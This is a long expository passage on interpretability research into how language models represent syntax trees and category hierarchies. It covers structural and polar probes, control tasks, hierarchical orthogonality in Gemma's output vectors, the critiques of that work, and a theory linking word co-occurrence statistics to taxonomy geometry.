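Distances alone can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", since both sentences have trees of the same shape. The polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) also uses angles. It learns a single matrix, trained to make squared distances match the tree, as before, and to make the vectors along two edges parallel if the edges have the same grammatical type and perpendicular if they don't. Each type then has its own direction, and the sign shows which word is the parent.

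Diego-Simón and colleagues scored how well angles separate the types, with 50 percent for guessing and 100 percent for perfect separation. The polar probe scored 95 percent and the structural probe 74 percent. A polar probe trained on a randomly initialised language model scored 50 percent. The raw activations scored 80 percent without a probe, probably because nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, and the kinds of words are a clue to the relation. On a stricter test, which requires the edge, direction and type all to be correct, the polar probe scored 70.2 percent in BERT-large, 60.6 percent in Mistral-7B and 62.9 percent in Llama-2-7B.

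The polar probe's two aims conflict. In "The cat chased the mouse", the edges from the nouns to their articles have the same type. If both edges are the same vector, the two articles are as far apart as "cat" and "mouse", at squared distance 2, although 4 edges separate them in the tree. A minimum spanning tree would still be correct, because the true edges remain the shortest. This may be why the polar probe recovered as many edges as the structural probe. So a high edge score is weak evidence that the longer distances match the tree.

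### Whether the probe does the parsing

A powerful enough probe could learn English grammar from the treebank and use the network only to find out which words are in the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. It randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to yourself, attach to the first word of the sentence, or attach to the last. A probe can follow these rules only by memorising which word has which rule. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real grammar minus its accuracy on the random rules.

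A probe with a single matrix, applied to ELMo's word vectors, found the right grammatical parent for 89.0 percent of words and the parent assigned by the random rules for 82.4 percent. A small neural network scored 92.3 percent on grammar and 93.0 percent on the random rules, so its high accuracy on grammar is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode sentence trees.

These probes predicted each word's parent. Hewitt and Liang did not run the test on the structural probe, so the evidence for that probe comes from the baselines. The probe recovers few edges from ELMo's context-free vectors, even though those vectors identify the words. Chen and colleagues show that this safeguard can easily fail. They put a small recurrent network, which reads the whole sentence, between the vectors and a flat probe trained on distance and depth together. The edge score on the context-free vectors rose from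 20.1 to 68.4 percent, so most of the parsing now took place in the probe.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticise control tasks for giving a word like "love" the same label everywhere, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the random task is to memorise each word's label, but a parser that did this would perform poorly. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe can memorise words, but not that it parsed the sentences by memorising words.

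### Word meaning and word order

A reader can guess how "chef", "cooked" and "soup" connect in a sentence from their meanings alone. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested whether probes also rely on meaning. They trained two probes on ordinary text and then applied them to grammatical sentences built from invented words, like "The florp who blicked to the dax was out of meeb". One was the structural probe, and the other learned to produce the right spanning tree without having to match every distance. Both did worse on the invented words, though in most cases still better than simple baselines. Part of their success on ordinary text therefore seems to depend on meaning. Some of the drop could also come from the language models, which had never seen these words and may have analysed the sentences less well.

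Word order is a bigger problem, because a probe that reads only word positions can get almost half of the edges in newspaper English right by linking each word to the next. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examined where the structural and polar probes fail, using BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are all old and small compared with the models of 2026. Besides natural text, the study used 80,000 generated sentences in which the distance between subject and verb could vary separately from the depth of the clause.

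Both probes were much better at linking words that were close together. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Depth also mattered, and for edges at depth 10 in natural text, the trained probes did no better than the raw activations. But closeness could outweigh depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, and the probes found such pairs more easily than the outer ones.

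A single phrase between subject and verb could mislead the probes. Given a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to attach the verb to "cat" as well as to "mouse". They made more errors when the nearer noun agreed with the verb in number. They made this mistake somewhat less often on BERT's vectors, perhaps because BERT reads in both directions. Llama and Mistral read only from left to right, so their vector for "mouse" can't contain information about the verb that follows.

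Word predictability made little difference to the probes' performance, which suggests that they do not just recognise familiar word combinations. They also did far better overall than a baseline based on word positions. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose several reasons for the failures: most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, the network may store grammar non-linearly, and it may sometimes get the grammar wrong itself. We therefore cannot tell from a probe's error alone what caused it.

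Researchers could separate the effects of word order and grammar with a stricter shuffled control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes steps of reasoning, shuffles labels only among steps at the same position in the chain, so information about position gives the real probe no advantage over the control. The equivalent for sentences would be to shuffle tree distances only among word pairs that are equally far apart in the text.

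### Phrases first, whole sentences later

Structural probes tend to do best in the middle layers of a network. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines how the tree builds up across layers, using 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and the two sizes of BERT. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe on a weighted average of that layer and all earlier ones, and recorded how many more edges it recovered than the previous layer's probe. They counted edges within phrases, such as the subject phrase, separately from edges that join the main verb to its direct dependents. The "expected layer" for each kind of edge is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements.

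In both models, phrases had lower expected layers than the links to the main verb, so BERT seems to build trees from the bottom up. But this order could partly reflect the probe's preference for neighbouring words, since links within a phrase usually join nearby words, while a verb may be several words from its object.

The same study tested whether this timing affects subject-verb agreement, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". It reports that the layer at which the main-verb structure formed was related to whether BERT ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one, even when the final tree was right. The result is suggestive, but the smaller BERT got 984 of 1,000 sentences right, leaving only 16 failures to compare.

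### Whether predictions depend on the decoded tree

If language models rely on the trees that probes decode, we might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) checked this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The grammar test used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence in each pair. A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

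The structural probe's scores explained only about 5 percent of the variation in grammar scores between models, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.117). Among 13 areas of grammar, only the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents showed a significant correlation. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a probe they designed to ignore grammar also correlated with one of the tests.

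Because the models had fairly similar scores, comparing them could miss a modest relationship. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by comparing sentences within each model. For four difficult constructions, they checked whether the probe found the edge that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four, the probe's result did not match the model's answer in 40 to 60 percent of cases for most models. Either the probe found the edge and the model chose the wrong sentence, or the probe missed the edge and the model chose the right one. This is roughly the rate we would expect if the two were unrelated. However, two of these constructions place a distracting noun near the verb, and structural probes make mistakes on such sentences. The models may have represented the right edge in a way that the probe missed.

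Only an intervention can show whether a network uses the decoded tree. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Tucker, Qian and Levy altered word vectors to change the grammatical information that a probe had identified. The network's behaviour sometimes changed as predicted, but the effects were not consistent across models and probes. In 2022, Eisape and colleagues intervened on GPT-2's internal states while it generated text. There is some evidence that altering a decoded parse can change predictions, but no general demonstration that language models rely on the geometry the structural probe finds.

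### What carries over to plans

A structural probe must be trained on correct trees, but it can then predict the trees of new sentences. Linguists had already annotated tens of thousands of sentences with grammatical trees, whereas researchers studying plans would have to create their own examples from tasks whose subgoals they already know. They would also have to decide which tree is correct. Linguists disagree about whether a preposition or its noun should head a phrase, and Hewitt and Manning chose to predict distances partly because distances depend less on such decisions. Similarly, a cook could reasonably divide making dinner into preparation and cooking, or into water and sauce, and a probe trained on one division might fail to detect the plan of an agent that used the other.

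The method also needs a vector for every node, but goals, unlike words, often have no specific position in the text from which to take one. Even when they do, the polar probe's angles would help less than they do with grammar, because every edge in a subgoal tree means "part of".

Order is as much of a problem for plans as for sentences. If we write the dinner tree as an outline, with each subgoal followed by its actions, and link each line to the next, we get three of the six edges right: dinner to water, water to pot, and sauce to tomatoes. A probe for plans has to do better than this, especially on edges between steps far apart in time, such as the one from dinner to sauce.

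## Category trees and the claim that levels are at right angles

Taxonomies are easier to study than plans because dictionaries already record which things are kinds of others. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) asked how a language model's vectors for *animal*, *mammal* and *dog* should be arranged. They started by specifying how adding a vector for *animal* should change a model's output, rather than by fitting a probe to known trees. They proved that the vectors must then show hierarchical orthogonality, meaning that the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent's vector. They found this pattern in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, but critics found the same pattern in meaningless categories.

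### What adding a concept vector should do

To choose the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its last-layer activation with a fixed output vector for each token in its vocabulary. A dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and it is zero when the vectors are at right angles. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its dot product. Adding a vector *v* to the activation therefore changes the log-odds of "dog" against "fern" by the dot product of *v* with the difference between the two words' output vectors, whatever text came before.

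Under Park and colleagues' definition, *v* represents *animal* if adding it makes animal words more likely but doesn't change the odds on narrower questions, such as mammal or bird, or on independent ones, such as English or French. The right angle follows in three steps:

1. Every animal word must have the same dot product with *v*. If "cat" had a larger one than "dog", adding *v* would favour cats over dogs. By the same argument, all other words share one lower value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value 0.
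2. Choose the length of *v* so that its dot product with each animal word equals its own squared length. All animal words then lie in one flat slice of the space, which passes through the tip of *v* at right angles to *v*.
3. Mammals are animals, so the mammal words lie in this slice. If the vector for *mammal* is their average, it lies there too. The step to it from the tip of *v* runs within the slice, at right angles to *v*.

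The third step simplifies the published proof, in which Park and colleagues do not assume that concept vectors are averages. They argue that the step from *animal* to *mammal* represents a narrower contrast, between mammals and other animals. Adding *v* must not affect this contrast, and they measure angles so that vectors with separate effects are at right angles.

Under the theorem, the step from *animal* to *mammal* is also at right angles to the step from *mammal* to *dog*, so by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the steps add up along a branch, as they do in a squared-distance embedding. But the theorem doesn't fix the angle between the steps to two siblings. A parent at (1,0) with children at (1,1) and (1,−1) satisfies it, even though the children are at squared distance 4 from each other, whereas a squared-distance embedding would put them at 2. A model could therefore show hierarchical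 orthogonality at every level even if the distances between its vectors did not match the tree.

### Whitening

A model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles between its output vectors. If we doubled one coordinate of every output vector and halved the same coordinate of every last-layer activation, all the probabilities would stay the same, but two output vectors that were at right angles usually wouldn't be any more. Anyone measuring angles therefore has to choose a scale for each direction first.

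Park and colleagues choose it by whitening, which rescales the output vectors so that they have equal variance in all directions:

*g*(*y*) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(*y*) − E[γ])

Here γ(*y*) is the original output vector of token *y*, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. If the vectors spread ten times as far along one axis as along the others, whitening divides that coordinate by ten relative to the rest. Three of the four researchers had earlier used whitening to estimate a scale on which independent concepts are at right angles.

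The result depends on this choice. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average but skipped the rescaling, the cosines were no longer close to 0. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.)

### Tests on 957 categories

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet. They counted every word in or below a category as a member, so "dog" belongs to both *mammal* and *animal*. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

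For each category, they looked for a direction onto which the members' whitened vectors all have about the same projection, well away from 0. They then multiplied this direction by the members' average projection to get the concept vector. If the members spread equally in all directions, the concept vector is their average.

Like a probe, such a fit could succeed for an arbitrary list of words, so Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector to 70 percent of its words and tested it on the rest. In theory, members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores dropped to about 0. Most of the categories therefore correspond to some real regularity in Gemma's output vectors.

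They also calculated what happens to the log-odds when one adds the difference between two concept vectors, such as *animal* minus *plant*, scaled to length 1:

| Contrast added | Average change in its own log-odds | Narrower contrast | Average change in its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | +5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | +9.83 | Crystal to food | +0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | +14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

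A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a mammal word over a reptile word barely change on average. But the standard deviation across mammal–reptile pairs is 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair rise or fall by a factor of about three, whereas the definition allows no change. Park and colleagues also fitted these vectors to all the words, including the ones they scored, so the table is weaker evidence than the test on held-out words.

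Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step to its child. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun and verb hierarchies, and also for nouns in a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B.

### Opposites, nonsense and random vectors

Critics reran the published code on categories for which they expected no such pattern. Joy words came out at right angles to the vector for *sadness*, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five categories, each made up of about a hundred random objects, gave similar plots. The original animal categories also did so after the critics replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones. They argued that the pattern appears because whitening pushes vectors towards right angles, and because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between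 two random vectors is typically about 0.02.

The result for joy and sadness is less damaging than it looks, because in Park and colleagues' theory any word outside a category should have a dot product of 0 with the category's vector, and joy words are outside *sadness*. The nonsense categories and random vectors are a bigger problem because they contain no taxonomy that a model could have learned.

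The critics use an example vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They invent a category "blegg" that contains *a*, *b* and *c*, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only *a*. They define a category's vector as the sum of its members' vectors, and state that the "blegg" vector is at right angles to the step from "blegg" to "lant". This is wrong for sums, because the dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1 and with itself is 3, so its dot product with the step is 1 − 3 = −2, not 0.

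The example works if the vector for "blegg" is the average of its members, (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. Its dot product with "lant" and its squared length are both 1/3, so the result is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The average also has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires, because its dot product with each member equals its squared length. The critics' conclusion therefore holds, and any other grouping of the six letters would also give right angles.

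### Why nested averages give right angles

The critics are right that meaningless categories can pass the test, but high dimension alone does not explain it. Suppose a parent's vector *p* and a child's vector *c* are unrelated and at right angles to each other. The step from parent to child is *c* − *p*, which contains the parent's vector in reverse. Its cosine with *p* is

−|*p*| / √(|*c*|² + |*p*|²),

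where |*p*| and |*c*| are the lengths of the vectors. If the lengths are equal, the cosine is −0.71, which is an angle of 135° instead of 90°. Park and colleagues used randomly chosen categories as parents in one of their controls, and the cosines were indeed far from 0.

The right angle in the six-token example arises because the parent's average includes the child's members. Suppose a parent has *n* words whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, and a child has *m* of those words. Each of the *m* shared words contributes 1/(*mn*) to the dot product of the two averages, so the dot product is 1/*n*. The parent's squared length is also 1/*n*, so the parent's average is at right angles to the child's average minus the parent's, whatever the words mean.

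Park and colleagues give essentially this derivation in an appendix, using an example that places "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a larger list that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". In their shuffled control, the output vectors also had right angles between levels when fitted to all the words, as the derivation predicts. The animal plots that the critics imitated also used all the words. A random parent is therefore too easy a control, and even nonsense categories would pass it as long as they were nested.

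### Resampling the words

Park and colleagues broke up the nesting by drawing a separate 70 percent sample of words for each category, so the sample for *animal* misses some words in the sample for *mammal*. The cosines stayed near 0 with Gemma's real output vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled ones.

We can check this number using averages of unrelated words. The dot product of parent and child is still 1/*n* on average. But the parent's squared length rises to 1/(0.7*n*), because an average over fewer unrelated vectors is longer, so the dot product minus the squared length is now negative. For a child with 40 percent of its parent's words, the cosine is −0.21, close to what Park and colleagues found.

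Real categories avoid this shift because their members have a lot in common, so the average over 70 percent of the animal words is almost the same as the average over all of them. The control therefore rules out the possibility that the right angles come only from shared words with nothing in common. It is much weaker evidence that Gemma's vectors follow WordNet's tree. If Gemma grouped words into tight but unrelated clusters, such as dogs, sandwiches and chairs, we could place dogs and sandwiches under an invented parent, and the right angle would survive resampling because every sample would still include plenty of words from both clusters. A stricter control would keep the smallest categories intact and shuffle which parents they belong to.

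The right angle isn't completely automatic when the vectors are related. Suppose a parent at (2,0) is the average of two equally large children at (3,1) and (1,−1). The steps from the parent to the children are (1,1) and (−1,−1), and their dot products with the parent are 2 and −2. These average to 0, but the angles are 45° and 135°. Cosines near 0 for each category are therefore more informative than an average near 0 across many categories.

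### Similarity between siblings

Better evidence for a tree comes from the similarity between siblings. In Gemma, the vectors for *mammal* and *bird* have a clearly positive cosine. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between two categories tends to be higher the closer they are in WordNet. Shuffling removes the similarity between siblings but not the similarity between parents and children, which remains because they share words.

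Right angles between levels do not guarantee that siblings are similar. In the six-token example, "lant" and a second subcategory that contains only *b* have the same parent. The step from the parent to each subcategory is at right angles to the parent's vector, but the subcategories' own vectors, *a* and *b*, are at right angles to each other. Sibling similarity is therefore a separate finding, and nested averaging cannot produce it from unrelated words. Similar siblings have overlapping vectors, and Park and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, may have difficulty disentangling such vectors.

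Even sibling similarity need not come from anything specific to language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) reports the same right angles in artificial vectors based on how often words appear near each other, including with separate 70 percent samples.

### From output vectors to inner layers

Park and colleagues take their concept vectors from a table of output vectors that is the same for every input, so the vectors describe how the model's vocabulary is arranged, but not what the model represents while processing a particular text. The whitening method applies only to the final layer, and they leave the geometry of inner layers open. They report no link to hyperbolic geometry, and their theorem does not require one because all its right angles fit in flat space.

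In 2026, several groups looked for category trees in other layers and other kinds of model. The broadest study is *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which covers all layers of 25 vision models and 19 language models. Shang and colleagues represented each category by the average of its members' vectors, whitened these separately for each model, and took the hierarchy from WordNet:

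| Cosine between | With the true parent | With a random category as parent |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Step to the child and parent | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Steps to two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 |

Shang and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the pattern is not a generic property of pairs of concepts. But −0.71 is what the formula above gives for two unrelated vectors of equal length, so this control has the same weakness as Park and colleagues' random parents. Shang and colleagues do not say whether a parent's average includes its children's members, and they report no shuffled control for the right angle.

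The reported average cosine between siblings gives some reason to suspect nested averages. If a parent is the exact average of its *k* children, the steps from the parent to the children add up to zero. If those steps also have equal lengths, the average cosine between two of them must be −1/(*k* − 1). The reported −0.30 falls between the values for four children (−0.33) and five (−0.25). Shang and colleagues also find the right angle at every layer, even though they say early layers of vision models hold mostly low-level visual features. We would expect averaging to produce right angles in those layers too, but a learned taxonomy to appear only later.

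*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) builds its category vectors with CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into the same space. The vector for each class at the bottom of the hierarchy is the average of its image vectors, and the vector for every higher category is the average of its children's vectors. A parent's dot products with the steps to its children therefore always average exactly 0, even if CLIP has learned nothing about the taxonomy. The small cosines in the paper could still be informative if the values for individual children were closer to 0 than expected, but the paper compares them only with random pairings, which can't show this.

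### Categories that change a model's answers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, provide stronger evidence from inner layers, but on a different question. They studied two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Many of the names, such as "Babe Ruth", are several tokens long, which Park and colleagues' method cannot handle.

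For each level of each hierarchy, Sakata and colleagues estimated a linear map from the activation for a child, such as "Osaka", to the representation of its parent, "Japan". They ran the map backwards to get a vector for being part of Japan. They then tested these vectors on branches of the tree not used to estimate the maps. For places, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only examples that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

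In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors identified the right parent in 52 percent of cases for research topics and 93 percent for organisations, with the other hierarchies in between. Sakata and colleagues then subtracted the true parent's vector from the activations and added the vector for another parent. After this edit, the model favoured the new parent in 35 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the hierarchy. For example, it placed the Indian town of Silvassa in Japan, but still called LeBron James a basketball player after an edit towards tennis.

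These edits show that a model's answer can depend on a category decoded from an inner layer. But decoding often worked where editing did not. In Qwen3 14B, the vectors identified the parent for 80 percent of organisms, while the edits succeeded for only 12 percent. Vectors estimated on one hierarchy also identified parents in many of the others, but were much less effective at changing answers there.

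Sakata and colleagues didn't test for right angles and couldn't have found them, because they scaled every vector to length 1. The step between two different vectors of equal length is never at right angles to either one. If the angle between a parent vector and a child vector is θ, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child is −sin(θ/2), which is nonzero whenever the two vectors differ. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Park and colleagues' theorem.

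Sakata and colleagues also compared the shapes formed by the concept vectors in the five hierarchies. The average distance was 1.88 between the shapes of different hierarchies and 4.87 between those shapes and the shapes formed by nouns in ordinary text. But they took the vectors for the ordinary nouns directly from the model, while the concept vectors had gone through the reversed maps and the rescaling. This processing may explain some of the similarity between hierarchies.

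Other results suggest that category trees may be harder to see in inner layers than in the output vectors. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B single words and compared the middle-layer activations with the arrangement they expected from WordNet. The match was better than with shuffled labels, but much weaker than for Gemma's output vectors.

Two studies may also find different angles if they use different contexts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared activations for the same words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about things such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Changing the prompt moved each word's activation in its own direction. The most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. A single vector for *dog* in an inner layer is therefore an average over contexts.

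### Averaging over the stages of a plan

A researcher studying goals could easily create nested averages by accident. To get a vector for a subgoal, they might average an agent's activations over the time steps it spends on that subgoal. The steps spent boiling water are also steps spent making dinner, so the average for dinner would include the activations used in the average for boiling water.

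Suppose each of the four actions in the dinner tree takes one time step, and the four activations have length 1 and are all at right angles. The dot product of the averages for "make a pasta dinner" and "boil the water" is 1/4, which is also the squared length of the dinner average, so the levels are at right angles, as the theorem requires. But we could also group filling the pot with chopping the tomatoes, and turning on the stove with crushing the garlic, and this wrong tree would pass the same test. To tell the two trees apart, we would have to check whether filling the pot and turning on the stove are more similar to each other than either is to the work on the sauce.

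## How word statistics alone produce category-tree geometry

In Gemma, categories that are close in WordNet have similar vectors. Nava and Wyart attribute this to the training text, where words that are close in WordNet also tend to appear near each other. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this tendency alone produces word vectors whose main axes split a taxonomy from its broadest branches down to its finest. A category tree in a model's vectors may therefore reflect the text more than how the model handles hierarchies.

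### From word counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart reduced English Wikipedia to words that WordNet lists as nouns, and counted how often any two of them appear within 16 words of each other. Let *P_ij* be the frequency of the pair and *P_i* and *P_j* the frequencies of the two words. If the words had nothing to do with each other, *P_ij* would equal *P_i P_j*. The strength of their association is

*M_ij* = 2(*P_ij* − *P_i P_j*) / (*P_ij* + *P_i P_j*),

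which is 0 for unrelated words and can't exceed 2. For weak associations it is close to the logarithm of *P_ij*/(*P_i P_j*), known as pointwise mutual information.

Word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a vector, learns only from such counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain that its vectors are approximately the ones whose dot products best match the table *M*. Each axis of these vectors comes from one eigenvector of *M*. An eigenvector assigns a number to every word so that multiplying by *M* only rescales the numbers, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. Words spread out more along axes with larger eigenvalues.

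The theory assumes that *M_ij* depends only on the distance *d* between words *i* and *j* in WordNet, through a positive function *f*(*d*) that falls as *d* grows. On average, Wikipedia fits this well, with *f*(*d*) = 1.967·*e*^(−1.235*d*). According to this curve, a parent and its child appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict, two siblings 1.2 times, and words four steps apart only 1.01 times.

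Individual pairs can be far from the average, and the published error bars show only the uncertainty in the average. Nava and Wyart treat the deviations as noise. Small noise mixes axes with similar eigenvalues but leaves the others nearly unchanged.

### What happens when two branches swap places

Both theorems concern complete binary trees. Let φ_ℓ be the pattern that gives every word at depth ℓ the same value and all other words 0. Let ψ_(*u*,*r*) be the pattern for words *r* levels below a node *u*, with a positive value on one side of *u*, the opposite value on the other side, and 0 everywhere else. The first theorem states that the eigenvectors of *M* can be chosen so that each has one of two forms:

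- Σ_ℓ *c*_ℓ φ_ℓ, which depends only on depth
- Σ_*r* *a_r* ψ_(*u*,*r*), which contrasts the two branches below a single node

The proof uses the symmetry of the tree. Suppose "flower" and "tree" are the two children of "plant". Swapping them changes no distance in the taxonomy, so *M* stays the same. The contrast between the two branches can be written as a vector with 1 for "flower", −1 for "tree" and 0 for every other word. Multiplying this vector by *M* gives 0 for every other word, because each is equally far from "flower" and "tree" and their contributions cancel. The contrast can therefore be treated separately from the rest of the tree.

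The second theorem puts the eigenvectors in order. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that depends only on depth and has the same sign for all words. For the contrasts, let λ^(*h*) be the largest eigenvalue at a node with *h* levels below it. In a tree of depth *L*,

λ^(*L*) ≥ λ^(*L*−1) ≥ … ≥ λ^(1),

so the main contrast at the root is at least as strong as the one at its children, and so on down. This is because the table of numbers that determines λ^(*h*) is one corner of the table for λ^(*h*+1), and enlarging a symmetric table can't reduce its largest eigenvalue.

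Both results extend to trees with more than two children per node, provided each node has the same number. They hold only approximately for WordNet because its tree is irregular.

### Seven organisms

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theory with a tree of the same shape as the one in our pasta dinner example. "Organism" is the root, "plant" and "animal" are its children, and below them are "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". The fitted curve gives *f*(0) = 1.967, *f*(1) = 0.572, *f*(2) = 0.166, *f*(3) = 0.048 and *f*(4) = 0.014.

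To find the eigenvalue for plants against animals, give "plant" the value *x* and its two children *y*, "animal" the value −*x* and its children −*y*, and "organism" 0. Multiplying by *M* replaces each word's value with a sum over all words, weighted by *f*. The new value for "plant" is

[*f*(0) − *f*(2)]*x* + 2[*f*(1) − *f*(3)]*y* = 1.801*x* + 1.047*y*,

and the new value for "flower" is

[*f*(1) − *f*(3)]*x* + [*f*(0) + *f*(2) − 2*f*(4)]*y* = 0.524*x* + 2.105*y*.

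In an eigenvector these must equal λ*x* and λ*y*. Eliminating *x* and *y* leaves λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0, and the larger solution is λ = 2.71. The contrast between "flower" and "tree" is simpler, with an eigenvalue of *f*(0) − *f*(2) = 1.80. The full list is:

| Eigenvalue | What the axis separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | Nothing, since all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Plants from animals |
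| 1.80 | "Flower" from "tree" |
| 1.80 | "Bird" from "fish" |
| 1.73 | "Organism" from the four most specific words |
| 1.20 | "Plant", "bird" and "fish" from "animal", "flower" and "tree" |
| 1.06 | "Plant" and "animal" from the other five words |

The coarse-to-fine order applies to the main contrast at each node. The root also has a second contrast, at 1.20, which comes after the finer splits and doesn't match any branch of the taxonomy, so someone reading the tree off the axes in order would have to know where to stop.

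### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

For a broader test, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 words that Gemma-2B stores as single tokens and sampled complete binary trees of depth 3 from WordNet, each with 15 words. Only 21 words could serve as the root of such a tree, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. They then compared the *k* strongest axes predicted by the theory with the *k* strongest axes of the actual vectors:

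*g*(*k*) = (1/*k*)‖*U_k*ᵀ*V_k*‖²

Here *U_k* and *V_k* contain the actual and predicted eigenvectors. The score is 1 if they span the same subspace and averages *k*/15 for random directions. The score must compare whole subspaces because axes with equal eigenvalues, such as the two at 1.80, can rotate into each other.

Both word2vec and Gemma's output vectors scored well above two shuffled controls. One control shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree, so the choice of words alone can't explain the higher scores. With trees of depth 2, most of the 144 available roots also scored above the second control.

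Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors from the eigenvectors of *M* instead of training the model, so the word2vec result tests only whether real word counts are close enough to the idealised ones. The Gemma result is more informative because Gemma was trained to predict the next token. However, the comparison with shuffled labels shows only that WordNet's tree fits better than a random arrangement of the same words, and a different sensible taxonomy might fit just as well.

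### Right angles without a language model

The most important comparison concerns the right angles that Park and colleagues found between a parent's vector and the step to its child. Nava and Wyart converted WordNet distances to associations with the fitted curve, then calculated vectors from them without using anything from a language model. When they applied Park and colleagues' method to these vectors, including the separate 70 percent samples of words, the cosines were again close to 0, though they varied more than Gemma's.

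Nested averages are again a likely reason, as we can see in the seven-word tree. If a category's vector is the average over its words, the cosine between *organism* and the step to *animal* is −0.02, and the cosine between *animal* and the step to *bird* is −0.04. If we use the words' own vectors, however, the cosine between "animal" and the step to "bird" is −0.60, an angle of about 127°.

As before, an incorrect category gives similar angles. If we group "animal" with "bird" and "flower", the cosines for the steps to "bird" and "flower" are 0.06 and −0.11. The order of the axes is a sharper test, since this category doesn't match any of the strong contrasts.

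Right angles in Gemma are therefore poor evidence for a mechanism that specifically handles hierarchies. But the comparison doesn't rule one out, because the artificial vectors had WordNet's tree built into them, and a model with such a mechanism could produce the same angles.

A direct test would be to change the text and retrain the model, but deleting a few sentences might not be enough. Karkada and colleagues studied the months of the year, which form a circle in both word embeddings and language models. When they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the circle remained in the word embeddings. The use of many other words varies with the season, and their associations with each month were enough to put the months in order. Similarly, removing every sentence that mentions both "bird" and "fish" would probably leave much of the animal branch intact.

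### Learning broad distinctions first

The strength of an axis may also determine when a network learns it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analysed networks that learn the properties of things, for example that a canary can fly. The networks are linear, meaning they only multiply their input by tables of weights, and "deep" here means two tables instead of one.

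The associations between things and properties can be split into separate patterns, each with a strength *s* called its singular value. In a hierarchical set of animals and plants, the pattern that separates the two groups is strong because it covers many things and properties. The pattern that separates birds from fish is weaker. If the network starts with very small weights, the time it takes to learn a pattern is approximately

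*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε on the starting weights. Apart from the logarithm, a pattern twice as strong takes half as long to learn. The network first separates animals from plants, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. With only one table of weights, the factor 1/*s* disappears and the network learns all the patterns at nearly the same time.

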